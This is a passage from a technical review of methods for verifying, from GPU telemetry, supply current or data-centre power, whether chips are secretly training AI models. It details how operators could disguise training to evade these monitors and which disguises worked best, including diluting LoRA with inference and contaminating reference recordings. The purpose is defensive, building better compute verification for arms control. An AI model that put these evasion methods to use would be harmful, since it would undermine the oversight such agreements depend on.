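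The split keeps each run's windows together, but different runs of the same workload can appear in both the training and test sets. With about nine runs per workload, the classifier has usually been trained on other runs of the program it is tested on. So the 98.2% mostly measures how well it recognises new runs of programs it was trained on. Gargiulo and Kulp used a harder test, in which they held out whole language models from training.

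The results for shorter windows also suggest that the classifier benefits from having seen the same programs in training. With five-second windows, accuracy was 98.15%, almost the same as with 30-second windows. A five-second window contains only five readings, too few to show a cycle of five seconds or longer or to calculate most of the autocorrelations. On this set of runs, the classifier can apparently identify most work from simple statistics such as average power and memory use, which barely change when the same program runs again on the same chip.

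The 97.6% figure is a better guide to what a verifier could expect with an honest operator, because most of the operator's programs will be absent from the verifier's recordings. For this test, Rahman and Tajdari removed every run of one ordinary workload, fitted the classifier to the other ordinary workloads, and repeated this for each one. The excluded workload could still closely resemble some of the training examples, since the inference runs include several sizes of the same Qwen model.

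*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) also supports the idea that language models share a recognisable training pattern. It used power readings from a single GPU and a verifier that learned only from recordings of Llama training. Qwen training runs fell close to those recordings, and inference fell further away. Training of BERT, an older type of language model, was borderline, and training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell far away. The verifier therefore recognised the training of modern language models rather than training in general.

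Accuracy was highest on new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model at a time, it was 99.8% on the B200 and 100% on each of the other eight. Each test chip was new to the classifier, but the other chips had run many of the same programs. Oddly, these figures exceed the 98.2% accuracy for all runs together, probably because the hardware test left out disguised training, though Rahman and Tajdari do not say so.

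A verifier would still need recordings from a good range of chips. A classifier fitted to a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. Accuracy stayed above 90% when a classifier fitted to one data-centre GPU was tested on another.

In the tests with disguises, every window comes from a training run, so accuracy equals the detection rate and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Rahman and Tajdari do not give a false-alarm rate for each refitted classifier, so the closest available figure is the 3.1% from the test on all runs. The 95.2% and 92.2% are averages that weight each family of disguise equally, so they apply to an operator who picks a disguise at random, but a real operator would look for the one that works best. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average over all 20 held-out families as 98.2%, but that average is 92.2%, and 98.2% is the accuracy on all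 runs together.

### Five rounds against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari played both the operator and the verifier. In each round, they designed disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how many it detected, and refitted it with the new recordings. They also tested the classifier on each family with that family's recordings held out. The ranges below run from the most to the least successful disguise in each round.

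| Round | Class of disguise | Caught by the classifier fitted to ordinary work only | Caught by the previous round's classifier | Caught when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard or how steadily the GPU works | 6–96% | The same | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
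| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier disguises, adding idle time, updating weights less often | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training across GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | White-box: fitting the disguise to the classifier | Not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A classifier with no examples of disguises did badly and missed one family in round 2 completely. A verifier therefore has to collect examples of disguised training as well as ordinary workloads.

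The held-out figures probably overstate the detector's performance on new disguises, because Rahman and Tajdari chose some of its features in response to the same disguises used in the test. After round 3, they added features for the energy used so far and for how closely power and memory use move together. After round 5, they added measures of how quickly memory fills at the start of a job, because one disguise had exploited the lack of them. The classifier therefore benefits from what they learned from past disguises, even when one family's examples are left out of training. Many families also closely resemble others. Training mixed with inference, for example, appears on one GPU in round 3, on several GPUs in round 4 and in white-box form in round 5.

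The detection rates for the previous round's classifier are a better guide to how well new disguises would be detected. In round 3, that classifier caught only 48% to 57% of the disguised training, compared with 87% to 100% in the held-out test. In round 4, it caught at least 71%, so the examples from earlier rounds helped somewhat with new disguises. In round 5, its detection rate for the most successful white-box disguise fell to 6%.

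The classifier detected five of the 20 families less than 90% of the time when each was held out of its training examples. Among the families that needed no knowledge of the classifier, low-utilization training evaded detection best. The classifier caught it 59% of the time when it was held out, and 11% of the time when the training examples were all ordinary work. A GPU that trains at low intensity has weaker power swings, so it looks more like a lightly used inference server. However, training is slower because most of the chip's capacity goes unused.

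Even the classifier fitted to ordinary workloads detected every run in which the operator used gradient accumulation to update the weights less often. It could hardly have relied on the dip in power at each update, because the dip is too short for once-a-second readings to capture.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did best on multi-GPU training, catching at least 99.6% of it in each of the four held-out families. They attribute this to the classifier learning to recognise gradient exchange between chips over NVLink. But none of their nine signals measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could only have detected this exchange indirectly, through its effects on power and utilization, or through PCIe traffic on cards without NVLink. The four families are also variations on two methods, so the examples the classifier learned from always included at least one family similar to the held-out one.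 The result is encouraging for detecting large training runs, which always use many GPUs, but it comes from a narrow set of disguises.

In round 5, the operator knew how the round 4 classifier worked. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, had a held-out detection rate of 87% when the operator diluted it with inference. Diluted LoRA had a rate of 43%, the lowest of all. LoRA's small updates leave little trace, and the inference mixed in with them hides most of what remains. The low rate matters most for rules on fine-tuning. It matters less for a limit on training large new models, because developers mainly use LoRA to adapt existing ones. Rahman and Tajdari treat this white-box knowledge as a disaster scenario, though others dispute that it would be rare.

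They also argue that dilution and idle time would cost too much at the scale of the largest training runs. They do not measure how much each disguise would slow training, but a rough estimate is possible. An operator who left a GPU idle 95% of the time would need 20 times as many chip-hours. If the operator mixed each training step with 20 inference batches of the same size, 3 of every 23 units of arithmetic would go to training, and the run would need nearly eight times as many chip-hours. Either would be a serious burden for a developer racing its competitors, though mixing in inference would be less of a burden for a company with real customers for it.

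### Untested hardware and workloads

All these results assume that the NVML readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari ran everything on single servers with at most eight GPUs, and trained no model larger than 70 billion parameters. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs in many servers, which exchange gradients over a network. Rahman and Tajdari expect the extra communication to make training easier to recognise. This is plausible because in many data centres traffic between servers passes through each GPU's PCIe connection, which NVML measures. Nobody has yet tested this prediction with this classifier.

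Every chip in the study was an NVIDIA GPU released since 2020. AMD and Huawei GPUs and Google's TPUs have their own telemetry, so a verifier would need new recordings and probably new features for them. Rahman and Tajdari also wrote all the disguises in PyTorch, the standard framework for AI programs. The study does not cover operators who write custom kernels, which give finer control over what the chip does from moment to moment.

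The short runs may also have helped the classifier, because the start of the job, when memory fills up, is a large part of the evidence in a three-minute recording. A training run that lasts for months starts once, or a few times if it crashes. A verifier who monitored the chip continuously would record each start, but one who took occasional samples would nearly always miss it, and the features that Rahman and Tajdari added after round 5 would then be of no benefit.

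The inference runs don't include servers that answer many users at once, which is the most common commercial case. These servers usually run less regularly than training, but one with a constant queue can work at an even pace, particularly if it handles only prefill. Rahman and Tajdari list multi-user serving and data-processing pipelines as gaps in their data. The 3.1% false-alarm rate may therefore not hold for a large inference provider, whose chips would produce many of the windows a verifier had to judge.

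## Classifying workloads from the current one GPU draws

An operator could forge NVML readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether a verifier could classify workloads using only the supply current of one H200, which they recorded with a Rogowski coil. They assumed the operator was an adversary who could rewrite the training program to disguise it.

The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings, sampled at about 10 million samples a second. Of these, 680 come from 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran four jobs (inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation), with ten recordings per job. The other 250 come from 25 non-AI workloads, with ten recordings each. Most models processed eight 512-token sequences at a time in both inference and full fine-tuning.

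The non-AI workloads are mostly single operations repeated in a loop, such as a sort, a Fourier transform or a memory copy. Some of them, including matrix multiplication, are also building blocks of AI models, which makes them harder to tell from AI work. But a real scientific program combines many operations and can produce its own repeating pattern in the current, so the results may not hold at a supercomputer centre.

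The classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. On language models that were not in its training examples, it had an accuracy of 97% (about 32 mistakes in 930 recordings) and a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955.

### Why the weight update is visible

The optimizer update stands out because the chip spends nearly all of it waiting for memory. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad et al., 2026), a study of memory use in training, counts about a dozen arithmetic operations and 16 bytes of memory traffic per parameter in a standard update. At the highest memory speed the study measured on an H200, moving the data for an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least 30 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take less than 2.

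The drop in power while a chip waits for memory depends on the chip. For *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues ran one program limited by arithmetic and another limited by memory bandwidth on H100s and H200s. The arithmetic program drew the full 700 watts allowed on both chips. The memory program drew about 350 watts on the H100 and 550 on the H200, whose faster memory uses more power. An update should therefore cause a smaller dip in power on an H200 than on an H100.

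Gargiulo and Kulp's coil registers only changes in current, so the dip in their recordings means that the current is fluctuating less strongly. The dip can be much deeper than the fall in power. During the update, a larger share of the remaining signal is at low frequencies.

The update also takes a fixed amount of time. In *Chopper* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing training on GPUs, the optimizer phase stayed the same length when batches and texts grew, because the number of weights had not changed. The forward and backward passes do get longer, so the update becomes a smaller share of the step. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a batch of 4,096 tokens, the two passes take about half a second if the chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, and the update is at least 6% of the step. With eight times as many tokens, the update could be less than 1%.

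### Thirty features and a slower sensor

The classifier consists of two random forests in sequence, as in Rahman and Tajdari's preferred design. Both use 30 features. Fourteen are the shares of the signal's power in 14 frequency bands between 20 Hz and 8 MHz, each starting at about 2.5 times the frequency of the last. Eight more describe the spectrum as a whole, such as its centre, its spread, and the frequencies below which 85% and 95% of the power lies.

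The remaining eight features describe the envelope, which is the strength of the current's fluctuations measured in successive 2-millisecond frames. They measure how much the envelope varies, how far its peaks rise above its typical level, how fast and how reliably it repeats, and how much of the time it is quiet. No feature depends on the absolute size of the signal.

Frequencies above 20 kHz contained at most 1.5% of the spectral power in inference or any phase of training, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz. The power supply helps explain why so little of the signal is at high frequencies. According to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), capacitors in and around the chip's package govern the fastest changes in current, while the voltage regulator and larger capacitors further away govern the slow ones. When the chip suddenly needs more current,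 the nearby capacitors supply it from stored charge, which smooths the current in the cable.

To find out how slow a sensor could be, Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate in steps and refitted the classifier each time. Accuracy was 96.6% at the full rate and 94.6% at the slowest, which was 256 times lower, at about 38,000 samples a second. It was only 92.1% at twice the slowest rate, so part of the difference is probably chance. The slowest rate is within reach of ordinary audio electronics, since a music CD stores 44,100 samples a second. At two bytes per sample, it produces 6.6 GB per chip per day, compared with 1.7 TB at the full rate.

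### Four disguises and what they cost

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 170 recordings of each. They hardened the classifier by adding disguised training to its examples, leaving out the disguise being tested. They also measured how much each disguise slowed training, which Rahman and Tajdari had not done. The slowdowns below are reductions in training tokens processed per second, compared with undisguised full fine-tuning of the same model.

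| Class of disguise | Detection rate | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | At least 99% | 56% | 55% | 34% | 28% |
| Throttling the chip | At least 99% | 39% | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Diluting training with inference | At least 99% | 56% | 55% | 55% | 48% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 48–88%; at least 98% with an added rule | 69% | 65% | 62% | 34% |

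A 28% reduction makes a training run take 1.4 times as long, and a 69% reduction makes it take 3.3 times as long. The table understates the slowdown from diluted LoRA for an operator who would have used LoRA anyway, because LoRA is normally much faster than full fine-tuning. Three of the four disguises slow training least on GPT-OSS 20B, the largest of the four models. But it is also the only one that uses just part of its weights for each token, so the table doesn't establish whether the slowdown shrinks with model size.

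Three of Gargiulo and Kulp's four detection rates are well above Rahman and Tajdari's average of 92.2% on held-out disguises. But that average covers 20 families of disguise, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp tried four, on a single GPU, and say their test was not comprehensive.

### A rule that looks for the dip

In a five-second recording of diluted LoRA, the update takes up only about 1% of the time, or 50 milliseconds. The 30 features describe the whole recording, so such a short event barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second check for recordings that the forests had labeled as inference. It uses a finer envelope, with frames of half a millisecond, and calculates:

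dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope) / (median of the envelope)

The rule changes the label to training if the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the spectral power around the deepest point lies below 10 kHz. The frequency condition is meant to exclude pauses, because an idle H200's signal consists mostly of high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz.

Suppose the envelope has a median of 10 units and its lowest 20-millisecond average is 3.2. The depth is 1 − 3.2/10 = 0.68, which is typical of the diluted LoRA recordings. This exceeds Gargiulo and Kulp's thresholds, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across versions of the classifier. If 70% of the power is below 10 kHz, the rule flags the recording. A pause might lower the average to 1 unit, for a depth of 0.9, but if only 20% of the power is below 10 kHz, the recording keeps its inference label.

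With this rule, the detection rate for diluted LoRA rose to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set each threshold at the lowest value that changed no label among the undisguised inference and non-AI recordings, so the rule could not add false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on others, the false-alarm rate rose by 2.5 percentage points for the classifier that had no examples of the disguise, and by 1.4 points for the one tested on new language models. A chip monitored around the clock produces 17,280 five-second windows a day, so an increase of 2.5 points would mean about 430 more false alarms a day.

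The 98% detection rate is also weaker evidence than the other rates that the method can catch a disguise it wasn't designed for, because Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule to catch this particular one. The rule has not yet been tested against an operator who knows about it.

Training on many GPUs could weaken the dip even if nobody is trying to hide the workload. Operators commonly divide the update among the chips, so each changes only some of the weights. Dividing a 30-millisecond update among eight chips shortens it to about 4 milliseconds. If the envelope drops by 68% for 4 milliseconds, its 20-millisecond average drops by only 14%, which is well below every threshold. Waiting for other chips' gradients might cause a separate dip, but recordings of single-GPU training contain no such wait.

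### The missing half of inference

The experiment's main weakness is that its inference recordings contain no decoding, which takes up most of an ordinary server's time. They also have no gaps between requests, because the prefill-style passes run in a continuous loop.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 serving runs with power readings every 100 milliseconds. Each cycle of requests began with a short, high-power prefill and continued with a longer decode at lower power. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, *AIMeter* (2025) found that power peaked nearly 90 watts higher during prefill than during decode. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that language models generally draw much less than a GPU's maximum power, and attributes this to decoding.

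Memory bandwidth limits both decode and the optimizer update, so a server that switches between prefill and decode alternates between compute-heavy and memory-heavy phases, much as a chip does in training. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, the requests started together and finished at similar times, so the power swings repeated regularly.

Duration should usually distinguish an update from decoding, since an update takes tens of milliseconds and decoding a long answer takes seconds. If decoding fills most of a recording, it sets the median of the envelope, so little of the recording counts as a dip under the dip rule. A brief decode between long prefills is most likely to look like an update. Gargiulo and Kulp set their thresholds using recordings without decoding, so their false-alarm figures do not cover it.

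### A test on new recordings

In November 2026, Kimpson tested the method on recordings that did include decoding. Kimpson used Gargiulo and Kulp's 1,610 published traces to refit their two main classifiers, one on undisguised work only and the other on disguised training as well. Kimpson then ran both on new five-second windows from another experiment on an H200. In the hardest cases, training and inference ran at the same time as separate processes on one chip. The table gives the share of windows that each classifier flagged as training.

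| New recordings | Classifier fitted to undisguised work | Classifier fitted to disguises as well |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Decode | 0% | 0% |
| Prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, with pauses to control its share (two runs) | 100% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, without such pauses (one run) | 0% | 100% |

The decode result is reassuring because neither classifier was trained on examples of decode. The other two results are serious failures. The hardened classifier would raise an alarm whenever an honest operator processed prompts, and the ordinary one missed a hidden training run completely. Hardening probably caused the false alarms, because it trained the classifier to label prefill mixed with a little training as training, which made it more likely to label prefill alone the same way. A verifier who looked only at the detection rates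 would choose the hardened classifier and discover the false alarms after installing it.

Each failure comes from a single run of about 14 minutes. Kimpson cautions that features above about 10 kHz are not equivalent between the two sets of recordings, because Kimpson sampled 200,000 times a second without a filter to remove higher frequencies. The refitted classifier also did worse than the original on Gargiulo and Kulp's traces, with a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.891 instead of 0.955.

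The size of the model may matter more. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the smallest in the original experiment. By the same arithmetic, its update moves only about 2.7 GB, which takes an H200 less than a millisecond at full memory bandwidth, so the clearest sign of training in the original recordings would be almost absent. The missed run is therefore weaker evidence about large models than about small ones.

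Differences in equipment cannot be the whole explanation. Kimpson also recorded 300 traces following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, with the same GPU and probe used for the new recordings. A classifier fitted to those traces caught 0.6% of the run that the ordinary classifier had missed, and it flagged all the prefill. Kimpson again warns against reading much into the comparison, because the 300 traces came from separate sessions and differently designed workloads.

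A verifier would meet those differences in practice, since an operator's programs will rarely match those in the verifier's library. When Kimpson fitted the same type of classifier to examples that included the prefill run itself, the classifier flagged only 4% of that run. Recordings of the operator's own permitted work may therefore help a verifier more than a larger collection of disguises.

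## Checking that a chip runs only declared work

A verifier could record the signals that an operator's permitted workloads produce and flag any later signal that differs, instead of teaching a classifier to recognise training. This signature check can be built without examples of prohibited work, but the operator has to declare everything the chip will run.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed this check because they expected that a government could fool ordinary classifiers by slowing its training down. Suppose training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. Slowing training until it also uses 20% would only double the time it takes, which a determined state might accept. Under their proposal, inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were running a particular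 model, and record signals such as power draw and network traffic. After that, they would need only the signals. To escape detection, hidden training would have to produce signals that match one of the recordings, which is harder than looking unlike training.

Scher and Thiergart expect the signals to depend very little on the content a model processes, so inspectors could record them while the model answered questions about sport and never see its work on national security. Inspectors would need the code again whenever the operator introduced a workload with a new signature.

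### The warhead template

Nuclear weapons inspectors face a similar choice. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes two ways to check that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. The attribute approach tests for general properties, such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium. The template approach compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that inspectors believe is genuine. A classifier that tests for training resembles the attribute approach, and the signature check resembles the template approach.

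Yan and Glaser write that templates are generally considered harder to cheat. Templates can also be very simple. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) note that a system from Sandia National Laboratories identifies warhead components from 16 numbers.

The most basic problem is making sure the reference warhead is real. Yan and Glaser suggest picking one at random from those deployed on missiles. This should work because a country that armed its missiles with fakes would be disarming itself. Picking a chip at random gives inspectors much less assurance, because the operator can change the chip's program in seconds, so they have to establish what the chip is running while they record it.

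### Signatures without a hostile operator

Supercomputer researchers have matched power readings to known programs for years. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, aimed to detect misuse such as cryptocurrency mining. They measured the current into a rack of 36 servers with one sensor and trained a random forest to identify benchmark programs from the readings. It identified three programs without error but only 3% of the samples of another, which it often confused with a similar program. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the approach on a different machine and reached macro-averaged F1 scores of 98% and 85% on two versions of a benchmark suite.

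Both methods choose from a list of known programs. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) grouped the power records of more than 60,000 jobs from Summit, a US supercomputer, and fitted a classifier that matches a new job to a group or, unlike those methods, labels it as unknown. When a new pattern becomes common, staff review it and add it to the known groups. In an arms-control setting, each addition would give the operator a chance to have prohibited work accepted as normal.

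*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also compared GPU performance counters with trusted recordings, to detect attacks by outsiders. It inserted markers around each kernel to compare one kernel at a time, which keeps small timing differences from accumulating. Average detection rates for four kinds of attack ranged from 95% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 9%. The method assumes that the counters are trustworthy and that the attacker has no special privileges on the machine, but an operator under inspection controls both the machine and its counters.

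### Fitting a detector to permitted work alone

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with sensors outside the chip, and ran one on a single H200. A Rogowski coil recorded 23.4 hours of supply current over several days. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. Kimpson disguised training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running the two at the same time, and lowering the chip's power limit.

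A random forest needs labelled examples of at least two kinds of work. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which needs only one. Wikipedia's *Isolation forest* traces the method to Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou in 2008. In Kimpson's version, each five-second window becomes 25 numbers adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's features. To build a tree, the program picks one of the 25 numbers at random, splits the windows at a random value, and repeats this on each part. A typical window has many similar neighbours and takes many splits to separate from them. An unusual window is soon alone. The score is:

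score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window, and c is the average for random data. With the usual sample of 256 windows per tree, c is about 10.2, so a window that averages 10.2 splits scores 0.5 and one that averages 6 scores 0.67. Kimpson built 500 trees from 680 windows of declared work, which is less than an hour of recordings.

Kimpson chose the threshold so that 5% of windows exceeded it in separate recordings of 170 decode windows and 170 idle windows. This put it at 0.629, or about 6.9 splits. Most of the windows above it were idle, so the threshold flagged decode much less than 5% of the time.

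The monitor checked a new, overlapping window every second. It started an alarm when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows and ended the alarm after five unflagged windows in a row.

### What the monitor caught

The check flagged every window in which training ran at the same time as inference, and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other ways of disguising training. These rates come from recordings that Kimpson also used to develop the method, although the forest was not fitted to any recordings of training workloads.

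On a separate test day, 192 training episodes, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with inference. Kimpson excluded four that the recording had cut short. The monitor detected all the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already active when 47 of these began, but Kimpson counted them as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. Training and inference never ran simultaneously on the test day.

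The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The test included less than half an hour of decode and no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but in so short a time that is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The test is therefore very weak evidence about false alarms on a busy server.

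For comparison, Kimpson fitted a random forest to labelled recordings of training and other work from the same GPU. The random forest also found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms during decode and detected only 76% of one run with irregular timing. The signature check did at least as well without any examples of training, though the difference in false alarms comes from a very short recording.

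### When the reference recordings are wrong

The signature check depends on two sets of reference recordings, one for fitting the forest and one for setting the threshold. Kimpson altered each set to see how the check would respond. A failure is "loud" if the check raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong, and "silent" if the check misses hidden training without raising such alarms.

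| Forest fitted to | Threshold set on | Training detected | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode | Decode | 164 of 188 episodes began during an existing alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode | Decode, idle | None of the 188 episodes | No alarms | Silent |
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle, 90 seconds of training | None of the hardest simultaneous run | Fewer windows flagged | Silent |
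| Decode, prefill, idle, about 4 minutes of training | Decode, idle | None of a full fine-tuning run, all of a LoRA run | No increase in flagged windows | Silent |

Inspectors could cause the loud failure if they recorded decode but forgot to record the chip at rest. Including idle only in the recordings that set the threshold is more dangerous. A forest that was not fitted to idle gives it high scores, which raise the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of nearly all training. Prefill was also missing from that forest, but the higher threshold kept it from raising alarms, so inspectors would notice a missing workload only if nothing else had raised the threshold.

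An operator could deliberately produce a silent failure by running training while the verifier is recording. The threshold is the score that 5% of the verifier's recorded windows exceed. Adding 18 training windows (90 seconds) to the original 340 makes training just over 5% of the total, which raises the threshold into the range of the training scores. If the verifier wants fewer false alarms and sets the threshold so that only 1% of windows exceed it, four training windows (20 seconds) are enough.

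Contaminating the forest's own recordings takes more effort. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the check missed an entire run of full fine-tuning but still caught LoRA. Training had to make up 60% before the check completely missed the run in which training and inference shared the chip without pauses.

### Protecting and testing the reference

Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and ensure the operator cannot train during them. In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, inspectors would do this by reading the code. To protect the operator's secrets, the inspectors might have to live on site and limit contact with their home country. But Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the chip is running the code they read.

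A verifier might also screen the recordings with a classifier fitted to training workloads from elsewhere. The hardened version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier would be a poor choice because it labelled all of Kimpson's prefill as training.

A verifier can catch some silent failures by having the chip run training openly and checking that the monitor flags it. Kimpson did this with the decode-only forest whose threshold had been raised by idle time, and the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the training windows, so a single test would have exposed the fault. The same test would not expose the 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings, because the monitor with that fault still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, even though it missed every window of the hardest disguised run.

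The test cases therefore have to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would. This removes part of the method's main advantage, because the verifier can build the detector without examples of disguised training but needs them to check that it works. Kimpson also recommends testing the monitor on new recordings of declared work, which would reveal most gaps in the reference before they caused constant alarms.

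### Thin margins and changing signatures

The scores for permitted and prohibited work were close. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while training and undeclared non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The ranges overlapped only at the first window of each decode run. The lowest-scoring window of hidden training scored 0.658, about two-thirds of one split above the threshold of 0.629. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, so a different hour of recording could have narrowed the gap.

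Kimpson's recorder also adds uncertainty because it did not filter out high frequencies, which appear in the data as false low-frequency signals. These false signals were negligible during training, but in idle recordings, where the current is small, they could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real signal. Idle recordings largely determined the threshold, so a recorder with a filter might give a different threshold.

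Signatures also vary from day to day. Kimpson built small references from about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% from the rest of the same run. The full reference, with recordings from several days, flagged 5 of 850 decode windows, although three of the five runs tested were part of the reference. The small references used a different flagging rule, so their rates are not directly comparable with the full reference's, but the results support Kimpson's advice to record each workload over several sessions.

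No operator in the experiment adjusted a disguise in response to the detector. The recordings also did not include LoRA fine-tuning diluted with inference, the most successful disguise against both Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's. An operator who knew how narrowly the hardest run had cleared the threshold would have an obvious reason to start with that run's disguise.

A commercial provider might serve dozens of models under changing demand, rather than one small model on one GPU, and would have to include every workload in the reference. Kimpson did not test how the check performs as the number of declared workloads grows. A more varied set of permitted signals would probably make hidden training harder to detect. Allowing small fine-tuning jobs would be a particular problem because their recordings would belong in the reference, and a 7% share of training in the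 forest's recordings was enough to conceal full fine-tuning.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check shows that the chip's activity differs from the declared work, but not that the chip is training a model. Undeclared non-AI work kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the random forest fitted to examples of training raised no continuing alarm. The signature check also flagged every window of a run that performed the training calculations but discarded each weight update, so the model never changed.

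A higher score is not stronger evidence of training either. The trees split windows only within the range of values found in declared work, so a window far outside that range takes no fewer splits to isolate than one just outside it. Training and non-AI programs therefore receive similar scores, even though their signals may look very different.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan. An alarm can indicate a possible breach only if the agreement requires the operator to declare every workload, including non-AI work. Otherwise, the operator could truthfully explain the alarm as permitted work that it had no duty to report.

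## Finding a training run in a data centre's total power

The signature check needs a sensor on every chip that the verifier monitors. A single meter on a building's main supply can replace thousands of those sensors if the chips' power rises and falls together, as it usually does in a large training run.

### Why thousands of chips pulse together

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which no chip starts the next step until all of them have exchanged gradients, so every chip waits for the slowest. A GPU can draw close to its rated maximum while it computes and close to its idle power while it waits. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports power readings from a large job on H100 servers, in which most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. The paper estimates that the power draw of a single data centre can swing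 by up to tens of megawatts.

Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 200 watts. If they vary in step, the total varies by 2 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the swings cancel, and the total typically varies by only 20 kilowatts, which is 200 watts times the square root of 10,000.

Estimates of the swing differ widely. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for server racks, puts the drop at 80% when an H100 starts to communicate. Kimpson and colleagues assume 30%, based on earlier studies. They measured a cycle of about 0.4% of the board's power on a single A100, which does not have to wait for other chips.

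Decoding for many users has no such steady rhythm, because requests join and leave the batch at every step. Servers also run independently of each other, so their power fluctuations partly cancel.

### A simulated data centre

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether they could detect the training cycle from a facility's power meter. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they generated power traces with a model that Ko and Zhu built in 2025 to study grid stability. In the model, training power is high for 55% to 80% of each step, and step length varies randomly by about 10%.

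Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the step rate. One overheating GPU or congested network link can slow every chip in the run for anything from seconds to hours.

In each trace, the main run takes 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs take the rest. In the comparison traces, inference replaces the main run but the eight small jobs remain, so the detector has to recognise a large run among small ones. Ko and Zhu's model has no inference, so Kimpson and colleagues designed their own inference signal, with random fluctuations for decode and brief pulses at random times for prefill. They deliberately made this signal noisy, and it varies more than training does in the frequency range they searched.

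### Following a wandering frequency

The simplest test is to look for a sharp peak in the spectrum of the whole recording. This test fails when the step rate drifts, because the drift spreads out the peak. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a frequency as it changes.

The tracker cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. It divides the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide, and calculates a contrast for every bin in every frame:

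contrast = ln(power in the bin) − ln(median power of all bins in that frame)

It then looks for the best path through the recording, choosing one bin per frame:

score = (sum of the contrasts on the path − number of bins moved) / number of frames

Here is a made-up example with four frames and four bins:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0625 Hz | 0 | 1 | 0 | **4** |
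| 1.0000 Hz | 1 | 0 | **4** | 1 |
| 0.9375 Hz | **4** | **4** | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

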